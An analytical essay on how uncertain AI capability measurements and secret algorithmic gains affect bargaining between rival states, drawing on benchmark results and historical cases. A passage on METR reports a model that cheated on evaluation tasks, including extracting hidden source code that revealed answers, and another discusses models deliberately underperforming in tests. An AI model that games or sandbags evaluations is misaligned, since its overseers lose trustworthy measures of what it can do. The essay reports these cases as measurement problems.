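ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released before GPT-6 Astra, scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

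OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products already used, without retraining its model Sol. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

A few weeks later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave two results for the new model from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores and the approximate cost of each run at four levels of reasoning effort.

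| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but made little difference with the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without those features. The better runs were also cheaper, so a foreign government could spend more on testing and get a worse estimate of the model's abilities.

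ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal setup, which makes comparisons fair. The other result shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, which a government estimating a rival's power would want to know. But a score of 99.9% is so close to the maximum that the test can't show how much harder a game Astra could handle.

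Comparing scores from different harnesses distorts the apparent speed of progress. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. A government that relied on the headlines would have overestimated the shift per round, Δ, and misjudged the current balance.

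ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The limits of a model's abilities are even harder to determine when it can build its own tools.

### Converting a disputed measurement into months

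METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need.

METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

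METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It also thought that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

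If horizons double every T months, the progress between a horizon of H₁ and one of H₂ takes

T × log₂(H₂ / H₁)

months. Going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes about 2.65 doublings, so at four months per doubling the choice between two ways of counting is worth 10.6 months of progress.

Long time horizons are hard to measure even without cheating. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

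The human times that METR uses as a yardstick are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The table converts each of these uncertainties into months, assuming that horizons double every four months.

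| Source of doubt | Effect on the horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Counting Sol's cheating as failure or leaving it out | 11.3 or 71 hours | 10.6 |
| Counting Sol's cheating as failure or as success | 11.3 or more than 270 hours | More than 18 |
| Confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 14.9 |
| Systematic error in the human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | 4.8 either way |
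| METR's statistical correction | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.3 |

Only some of these illustrative figures matter to a negotiator. If METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor, and the gap in months between two countries' models stays the same. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis supports this. Changing the test setup doesn't always matter much either. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with new tasks and software, most results stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. But Sol's cheating affects Sol's result specifically, so it can change the apparent gap between Sol and a rival's model.

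At a shift of 0.01 a month, 10.6 months is worth 0.106 of the stake. In the main example, a hidden lead made a low offer worthwhile at only 4.3 months. The danger arises only if one side knows better than the other where in the range the model lies, and OpenAI probably did. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly because OpenAI had shared further benchmark scores with METR.

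METR has since adopted a test suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's new results on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours equals 9.5 months of progress, slightly less than at the earlier pace.

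The newer figures also allow a rough check on the old ones. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours, a model on the same trend ten weeks earlier would have had a horizon of about 26 hours, between METR's first two estimates for Sol. The check is weak because the two suites differ and METR estimated most of the human times in the new one. Anyone negotiating in June would not have had this check, because it only became possible months later.

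### When a test overstates a model's power

Test conditions can also be too generous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, of three OpenAI models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none.

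Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI thought the models could probably do more than the results showed. But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quoted AISI admitting that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what Astra can do from inside a network, but doesn't show that Astra could have got in from outside.

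AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop public versions of the models from helping with cyberattacks. A government testing its rival's model through a public service would face those safeguards, while the rival's own agencies might get a version without them. The two states could then run the same test on the same underlying model and get very different results.

Good scores may also exaggerate how useful a model is. The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that tests favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure already includes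 an allowance for vague instructions and faulty tools.

Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In METR's November update, according to Faisal, models had to design tests that METR could use in its research. None of the designs was good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5's came close.

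These results make it more likely that a big lead in test scores translates into a smaller lead in power. They don't show how large the lead in power is, because testers may have failed to bring out the models' full ability on real work too. A negotiator estimating p has to allow for both undiscovered ability and ability that is of little use outside a test, because overlooking them would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

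### When one side finds a better method first

As long as neither side knows that a model could do more, both sides share the uncertainty, and it need not block a deal. One side gains private information when it finds a way to get more out of the model and doesn't tell the other. The developer usually has the best chance of finding one. OpenAI already knew which settings it had trained Sol to use, and it could have kept their effect on the scores to itself.

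Outsiders sometimes discover a model's hidden abilities before its developer does, or help the developer discover them. OpenAI began its investigation after reading ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, foreign engineers can experiment with it as freely as the developer can. But a foreign state that found a better way to draw out the model's abilities could use the model too, so it would gain much of the same capability.

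The amount of private information can rise and then fall. Suppose that when a closed model comes out, both states think there is a 30% chance that an undiscovered method would add 0.10 to the model owner's share, which is ten months of progress at the usual rate. If the method exists, each month the owner has a 20% chance of finding it and the other state has a 5% chance. For simplicity, the method adds nothing to the owner's power until it is discovered, and neither state reveals what it finds.

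At first neither state has private information. The chance that the owner alone has found the method is 6% after a month, peaks at about 17% after seven or eight months, and falls to 9% after two years as the other state catches up. With the costs used earlier, an uninformed state would make a low offer throughout, so talks would fail with roughly these probabilities. In this example, a review eight months after release would be more dangerous than one held immediately or after two years.

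The same thing can happen after an agreement is in force. Suppose two states had agreed to use no model that scored above 25% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. Sol would have complied with its score of 13.3%, even though it could reach 38.3%. Inspectors looking for new training runs would have missed the higher score, because OpenAI only changed two settings to get it. An agreement that limited only pretraining would also have missed most of the gains that Mowshowitz describes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

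A change of settings takes effect at once, so the other state gets no warning. It may learn of the change only when its rival rejects an offer that both would have thought fair a week earlier.

Companies may closely guard valuable methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A rival government would therefore lack evidence that even the people who had it could not interpret with confidence.

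### Proving that a model cannot do something

A state can prove that its model can do something by letting witnesses watch the model do it, but it has no comparable way to prove that the model lacks an ability, because the test may have caused the failure. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

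Similarly, AISI's results leave little doubt that Astra can attack a network like Zero Energy from the inside, but they do not show that it can do nothing worse. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would have to prove that it had no further capabilities in reserve. Iraq faced a comparable problem during the 2003 weapons inspections.

Repeated failures to bring out an ability lower suspicion, but only to a point. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's model has a dangerous ability. If the model has it, each method the testers try has an independent 40% chance of bringing it out. After five failures the estimate falls to 3%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the ability, if it exists, appears only under a method the testers don't know. Five failures then lower the estimate to 12%, and no number of failures can lower it below about 9.7%. A single success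 at any stage would raise it to 100%.

Testing can make a government complacent as well as better informed. With a 9.7% estimate and a joint cost of 0.10, a low offer is worthwhile if the suspected ability is worth more than about 1.1 months of progress. When the estimate was 30%, the threshold was 4.3 months. A rival that knows it has the ability will refuse a low offer that the government would not have made before the tests.

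A model might also deliberately underperform in a test. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), and OpenAI's answers to a list of its questions increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR could use these answers because OpenAI had agreed to cooperate and had let it examine the model. Two rival governments might agree to test a model together, but each would still have reason to doubt the other's answers about the methods it had not tried.

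## Secret improvements in algorithms

Testing a rival's released model, however well, gives little warning of its next one. The next model depends on how much computation the rival has and how well it uses it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the product of the two as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

Better algorithms or training data can triple a developer's efficiency, letting it reach a given capability with a third of the computation, or a greater capability with the same amount. Outsiders can use buildings, power use and chip purchases to estimate training compute, but not the gain in efficiency.

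Comparing chip counts can misidentify which state is ahead when one has secret algorithmic improvements. Suppose a state has half as many chips as its rival, but its secret methods are three times as efficient. It then has 1.5 times its rival's effective compute. Larger hardware gaps are harder to overcome this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

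### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. The best-known estimate, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024, is about 3x a year. It covers only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about 6x. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that this score, C, depends on training compute, F, as follows:

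C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares one training recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and with k at 0.168 this gives a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. But the estimate of k rests on only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4x, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the whole range runs from 1x to 50x.

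The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, MIRI tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach it and fits a line to the decline between 2023 and 2025. The median decline is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x. MIRI's best guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

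MIRI measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the output of a model that has reached it (distillation).

The method is sensitive to bad data. An early version gave 200x because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Removing them left the median at 16x and lowered the weighted average only to 44x, so the critic withdrew the point but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

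Anson Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI article is a gain of 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with a range from 2x to 50x. He finds it suspicious that this rate implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain. Some of it may come from a few old innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger.

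*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a finished model, which determines how many AI researchers a data centre can support. Its pooled estimate works out at an improvement of about 2.5x a year.

### What a secret gain is worth in months

If efficiency grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by G^(t/12) in t months. A secret gain of m is worth the number of months, L, that ordinary progress would take to produce it. Setting G^(L/12) equal to m gives

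L = 12 ln m / ln G

The table applies this to a hidden threefold gain.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain (G) | Worth of a hidden 3x gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model | 2.5x | 14.4 months |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 12.0 months |
| Training of leading models | 6x | 7.4 months |
| All training, including post-training | 10x | 5.7 months |
| Catching up, median | 16x | 4.8 months |
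| Catching up, weighted average | 60x | 3.2 months |

A secret improvement of a given size is worth fewer months of progress when everyone improves faster. In the main example, a low offer became worthwhile once the secret was worth 4.3 months. Reaching that point takes a hidden gain of 1.5x if everyone improves by a factor (G) of 3 per year, 1.9x if G is 6, and 4.3x if G is 60.

The frontier rate is probably a better guide than the catch-up rates to how long rivals would take to match a hidden improvement. If a developer hides both its method and the resulting model, rivals have no proof that the gain is possible and no model to learn from, so they must make the gain themselves at roughly the frontier rate. A 3x gain would then take them about six or seven months.

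A secret algorithmic improvement is worth fewer months of progress when chips are also growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. Combined with a 6x yearly gain in efficiency, effective compute would grow 30x a year, and a secret 3x improvement would be worth only 3.9 months of overall progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows 10x a year, which would make the secret worth 5.7 months. These figures fit the bargaining examples better while both sides keep adding chips, because the shift of 0.01 a month in those examples represents progress from all sources. If both sides froze their chips, the secret would be worth more months, but each month would shift the balance by less.

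The formula also works only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. At 6x a year, those gains equal 12 and 22 months of progress. A secret like this is more useful to the side with more chips, so it would add to a visible hardware lead rather than make up for having fewer chips.

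An agreement that limits training compute has to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that efficiency improves 3x to 60x a year. It points out that the limit must keep falling as efficiency improves, and that training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If a treaty cuts its limit threefold each year but efficiency improves sixfold, a developer can double its effective compute every year without breaking the treaty.

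### How well outsiders have judged efficiency

Some evidence suggests that counting chips works better than these calculations imply. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Efficiency mattered far more among smaller models, where some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models made at least 41 times better use of compute than the least efficient tenth.

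However, the sample leaves out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering and have changed the relationship between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks.

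A government that ranked the two models by the size of their training runs would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development would have been a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of it paid for experiments, which can produce an efficiency gain long before anyone uses it in a large training run.

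The best-known surprise came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the winter of 2024–25. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours for about $5.6 million. Simon Willison's *DeepSeek v3* notes that Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours on Llama 3.1 405B, and that V3 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* says that some people in Silicon Valley doubted the company's cost claims, but that a later peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model vindicated them.

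Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked the claim that training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The figure was possible, since a 55-day run on DeepSeek's chips would have needed only about 23% of their theoretical speed. V3 also had design improvements that Llama 3 70B lacked, which explained how it could perform better with about half the compute. The check started from DeepSeek's own account of its training and could show that the account was consistent, but outsiders could not have worked out V3's efficiency from the chips alone.

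Outsiders also disagreed about how remarkable V3 was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual decline. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, also described V3 as unsurprising. Whether they were right depends on G, the yearly efficiency gain. If G is 6x, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 3 to 4.5 over seven to ten months, so V3's elevenfold saving would be a breakthrough. If G is 20x, the expected saving is 6 to 12 times, and V3 was on trend. Llama 3.1 405B may also have been an inefficient model to compare V3 with.

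In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) disclosed their spending on research computation as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI compared this spending with estimates of the compute used to train their published models and found that final training runs took up only a minority of the spending, as at OpenAI. Without these disclosures, outsiders could have estimated the training runs but not the experiments behind them.

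### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, and developers publish figures on how much. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

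These statistics are hard to compare or check. Tadepalli notes that each company reports something different and that it is unclear whether any of it is what forecasters need. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far it had automated each one, but it published only the totals. METR's published assessment is of limited help because of the cuts already described.

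Even an accurate share would not show how fast research is going. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people do the rest. The tasks depend on each other, so slow human work holds up everything else. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed what people would produce alone multiplied by

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. If Anthropic's 26% were the right α, the limit would be about 2.2 times human output. The actual figure would be about 1.7 if the company's AI systems supplied as much labour as its human researchers, and 1.2 if they supplied a fifth as much. Which of these is true depends on how much work each chip does, and that is an efficiency figure companies don't publish.

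Automating research also removes some of the signs that outsiders rely on. Tadepalli estimates growth in research effort from staff numbers, which rose about 2.3x a year at OpenAI. If AI systems do more of the work, a laboratory can expand its research without hiring, and outsiders can't easily distinguish the chips running its AI researchers from those serving its customers. Suppose a developer secretly raises its yearly efficiency gain from 6x to 12x. After a year, it is twice as efficient as its rival expects, a hidden lead of 4.6 months at the old rate.

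A sudden jump is also possible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which better software makes AI systems better at improving software, so progress accelerates without new hardware. This happens in 49% of simulations in Tadepalli's model, though he warns that this is not the probability that it will happen. That share depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, ranging from 0% in the slowest fifth of cases to 85% in the fastest. Epoch AI is more sceptical, because many gains may appear only when developers also scale up their training runs, which takes more chips.

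Ho and colleagues tested whether public test results could reveal such a change, using simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Under moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a government that thought there was a 20% chance of one should raise its estimate only to about 40% after an alarm. Three months at double speed would give the developer three extra months of progress. If the developer also held each model back for 1.4 months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its hidden lead would reach 4.4 months by the time the method detected the change.

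### How long a method stays secret

A secret improvement gives a lead only until the rival has it too. Suppose a share q of a developer's efficiency gains are its own discoveries, and each stays secret for D months. At any moment, the rival lacks the discoveries of the last D months, which together amount to a hidden gain of G^(qD/12). Putting this into the formula for L cancels G and leaves

L = qD

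This helps because nobody knows G well. For the smallest models that reach a modest score, Mertens and colleagues find that company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the gains in efficiency, which suggests a q of about one half. At that value, the hidden lead stays below 4.3 months as long as secrets last less than about eight and a half months. If the rival has its own secrets, its qD has to be subtracted from this lead.

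D is harder to find. Publishing a method reduces D almost to zero. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes how much of its method DeepSeek shared, including many details that surprised outsiders. Amodei expected other developers to apply the company's innovations soon. But a company that wanted to keep its lead would not publish its method.

Rediscovery takes longer. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. In both cases, rivals could see the capabilities. Mertens and colleagues think that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, because companies differ so much in efficiency. Companies that can learn from the frontier might also spend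 a smaller share of their compute on experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fitted this idea and Z.ai's did not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

Staff who change employers take what they know with them. Some methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation, while others depend on data and software that would take a team months to rebuild. Moves between American companies shorten the time a method stays secret within the United States without revealing anything to Beijing, so a method that is common knowledge in San Francisco could still give the country a hidden lead. D may therefore be longer for bargaining between states than for competition between companies.

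Theft can shorten a rival's lead, as in the espionage cases already described, but a stolen method is less immediately useful than a stolen model. A state gains little from a training method until it has used the method to train a model, which can take months. In the meantime, though, it has a better idea of how far ahead its rival is.

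## Reasons to conceal, reveal or exaggerate capability

A state with a hidden lead could remove the danger to its talks by proving that the lead exists, but often it won't, and sometimes it can't. In Fearon's account, states try to look strong to get better terms. A state can also gain by looking weaker than it is, and whether it does better to look strong or weak depends on what its rival would do if it knew the truth.

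### Reasons to hide strength

In late September 1950 the American government had to decide whether its forces in Korea should cross the 38th parallel into the North. It looked for signs that China would intervene and found few. Beijing had not prepared for air raids or mobilised its economy. Even in late November the American command thought there were at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in Korea, facing over 440,000 United Nations troops. In fact China had moved in more than 300,000 soldiers along mountain roads, with orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared. Their counter-attack defeated the offensive that General MacArthur launched on 24 November.

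China wanted to keep the Americans out of North Korea, but it hid the army that might have deterred them. Slantchev points out in *Feigning Weakness* that American aircraft could have destroyed those troops if the Americans had spotted them in time. Showing the troops would have improved China's chance of a settlement but worsened its prospects in a war if no settlement came.

In Slantchev's model, a state that is either strong or weak makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If its opponent refuses, they fight, but the opponent can mobilise first, which is worthwhile only against a strong state. For illustration, suppose a strong state would win 80% of the time against an unprepared opponent and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak state would win 30% and 28% of the time. Mobilising costs 6.5% of the stake, war costs each side another 5%, and the opponent thinks there is a 40% chance that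 the state is strong.

In one equilibrium, a weak state always demands 0.475, while a strong state demands 0.715 half the time and 0.475 the other half. The opponent refuses the higher demand 79% of the time and mobilises. It refuses the lower demand 40% of the time and fights unprepared, because that demand has lowered its estimate of the chance that it faces a strong state to 25%. The strong state's average payoff is 0.585 whichever demand it makes.

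Slantchev finds that a strong state hides its strength less often when surprise is worth more. An opponent with more to fear from surprise needs less suspicion before it prepares, so modest demands fool it less often. If the strong state could win 90% of the time against an unprepared opponent, it would feign weakness only 29% of the time.

An AI system that can break into foreign networks fits this model well, because a government that knows its networks are vulnerable can repair them. A rival that asks for modest terms may be weak, or it may be keeping an attack in reserve.

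States also hide capabilities so that others won't copy them, steal them or attack before they are ready. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of South Africa, which built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. It kept the programme secret because it feared isolation or retaliation, and no rival raced to match it. The paper also cites work by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states keep their capabilities private to get better terms, even though this makes war more likely.

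### Reasons to show it

A state that keeps a capability secret can't use it to win concessions, because its rival doesn't know about it. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in long peacetime competitions states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. By this reasoning, a state is least likely to reveal a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

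AI capabilities differ a good deal in how much a state loses by revealing them. It loses little by showing that it has more chips, because knowing this doesn't help a rival to neutralise them. If it reveals a particular flaw in a rival's network, the rival can fix the flaw and make it worthless. A rival that learned of a training method would copy it.

The prospect of better terms may not be enough to make a state reveal a lead. In the main example, a rival that is 0.10 ahead can get 0.55 by ending the talks. If the uninformed state makes the offers, it would offer only 0.55 even if it knew about the lead, so the rival gains nothing by proving it. If proof helped the other state counter even a small part of the lead, the rival would do better to stay silent and refuse any offer below 0.55.

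The rival has more reason to prove its lead if it makes the demands. Without proof, it demands 0.65 and the other state refuses half the time, so the rival gets 0.60 on average. With proof, it is sure to get 0.65. It would therefore prove its lead even if countermeasures then erased up to half of it. If the uninformed state makes the offers instead, it could promise better terms in return for proof, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it had seen the proof.

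States can also reveal what a system does without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), responding to Green and Long in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could convince others that it can hit ships at a given distance while keeping the technical data secret. OpenAI did something similar when it published mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, which show the model's mathematical ability but not how OpenAI trained it. A rival government would care more about other abilities, which the proofs don't show.

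A state can demonstrate a capability to influence both rivals and allies. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as attempts to deter potential rivals. Holmes notes that a show of strength can reassure allies and attract new ones. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how the United States revealed aircraft such as the B-2 bomber, and suggests that disclosure can also lead a rival to spend money on defences.

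AI companies want to impress customers and investors. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending because they wanted to sell shares, not because a foreign government had asked. Such disclosures may reveal things that the company's own government would rather hide. Companies probably disclose least about abilities that nobody would pay for or that would alarm the public.

### Exaggeration and the missile gap

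In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete and would give way on foreign policy.

The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was ahead, and privately estimated that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building faster. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that Khrushchev acknowledged his claims were a bluff.

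Some suggest that the Americans might not have raced to build missiles if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims about their own arsenal. But the Soviet Union had almost nothing to show. Khrushchev could have credibly calmed the Americans only by revealing that his boast was false, and he would then have lost his leverage for the concessions he wanted.

An AI company can exaggerate without saying anything untrue. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was a real result, but comparing it with an older model's score was misleading because the two models were tested with different harnesses. Since a company would praise a mediocre model too, a foreign government should give little weight to its praise and more to results that outsiders can check. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government that believes the praise has more reason to strike, so a boast meant for investors could unintentionally raise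 the risk of an attack.

### Why silence does not prove weakness

Economists' unravelling argument, first made about sellers who know the quality of their goods, suggests that secrecy should defeat itself. Suppose a government's hidden lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months, and the government can freely prove how long it is. If it proves nothing, the other state offers terms that match the average lead of governments that stay silent.

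If rivals assume that a silent government has the average lead among silent governments, and that average starts at six months, any government more than six months ahead does better by proving it. The remaining silent governments are three months ahead on average, so those with leads of more than three months now prove theirs too. This continues until only a government with no lead stays silent, and its silence reveals that it has none.

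The argument assumes that a government loses nothing by proving its lead. If it instead loses the equivalent of two months' lead, because the other state can copy or counter part of what it sees, governments up to four months ahead stay silent. If the loss is equivalent to six months, no government discloses anything. An AI developer could face a loss like this if it could prove its lead only by letting inspectors see its training methods.

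Unravelling also stops early if the other state can't tell whether a government knows of a lead it could reveal. Companies may not have told their governments about unreleased models. If there is an even chance that a government knows nothing about its companies' lead, governments with leads of up to about five months can stay silent and pass for ignorant. That is longer than the 4.3 months at which a low offer became worthwhile in the main example.

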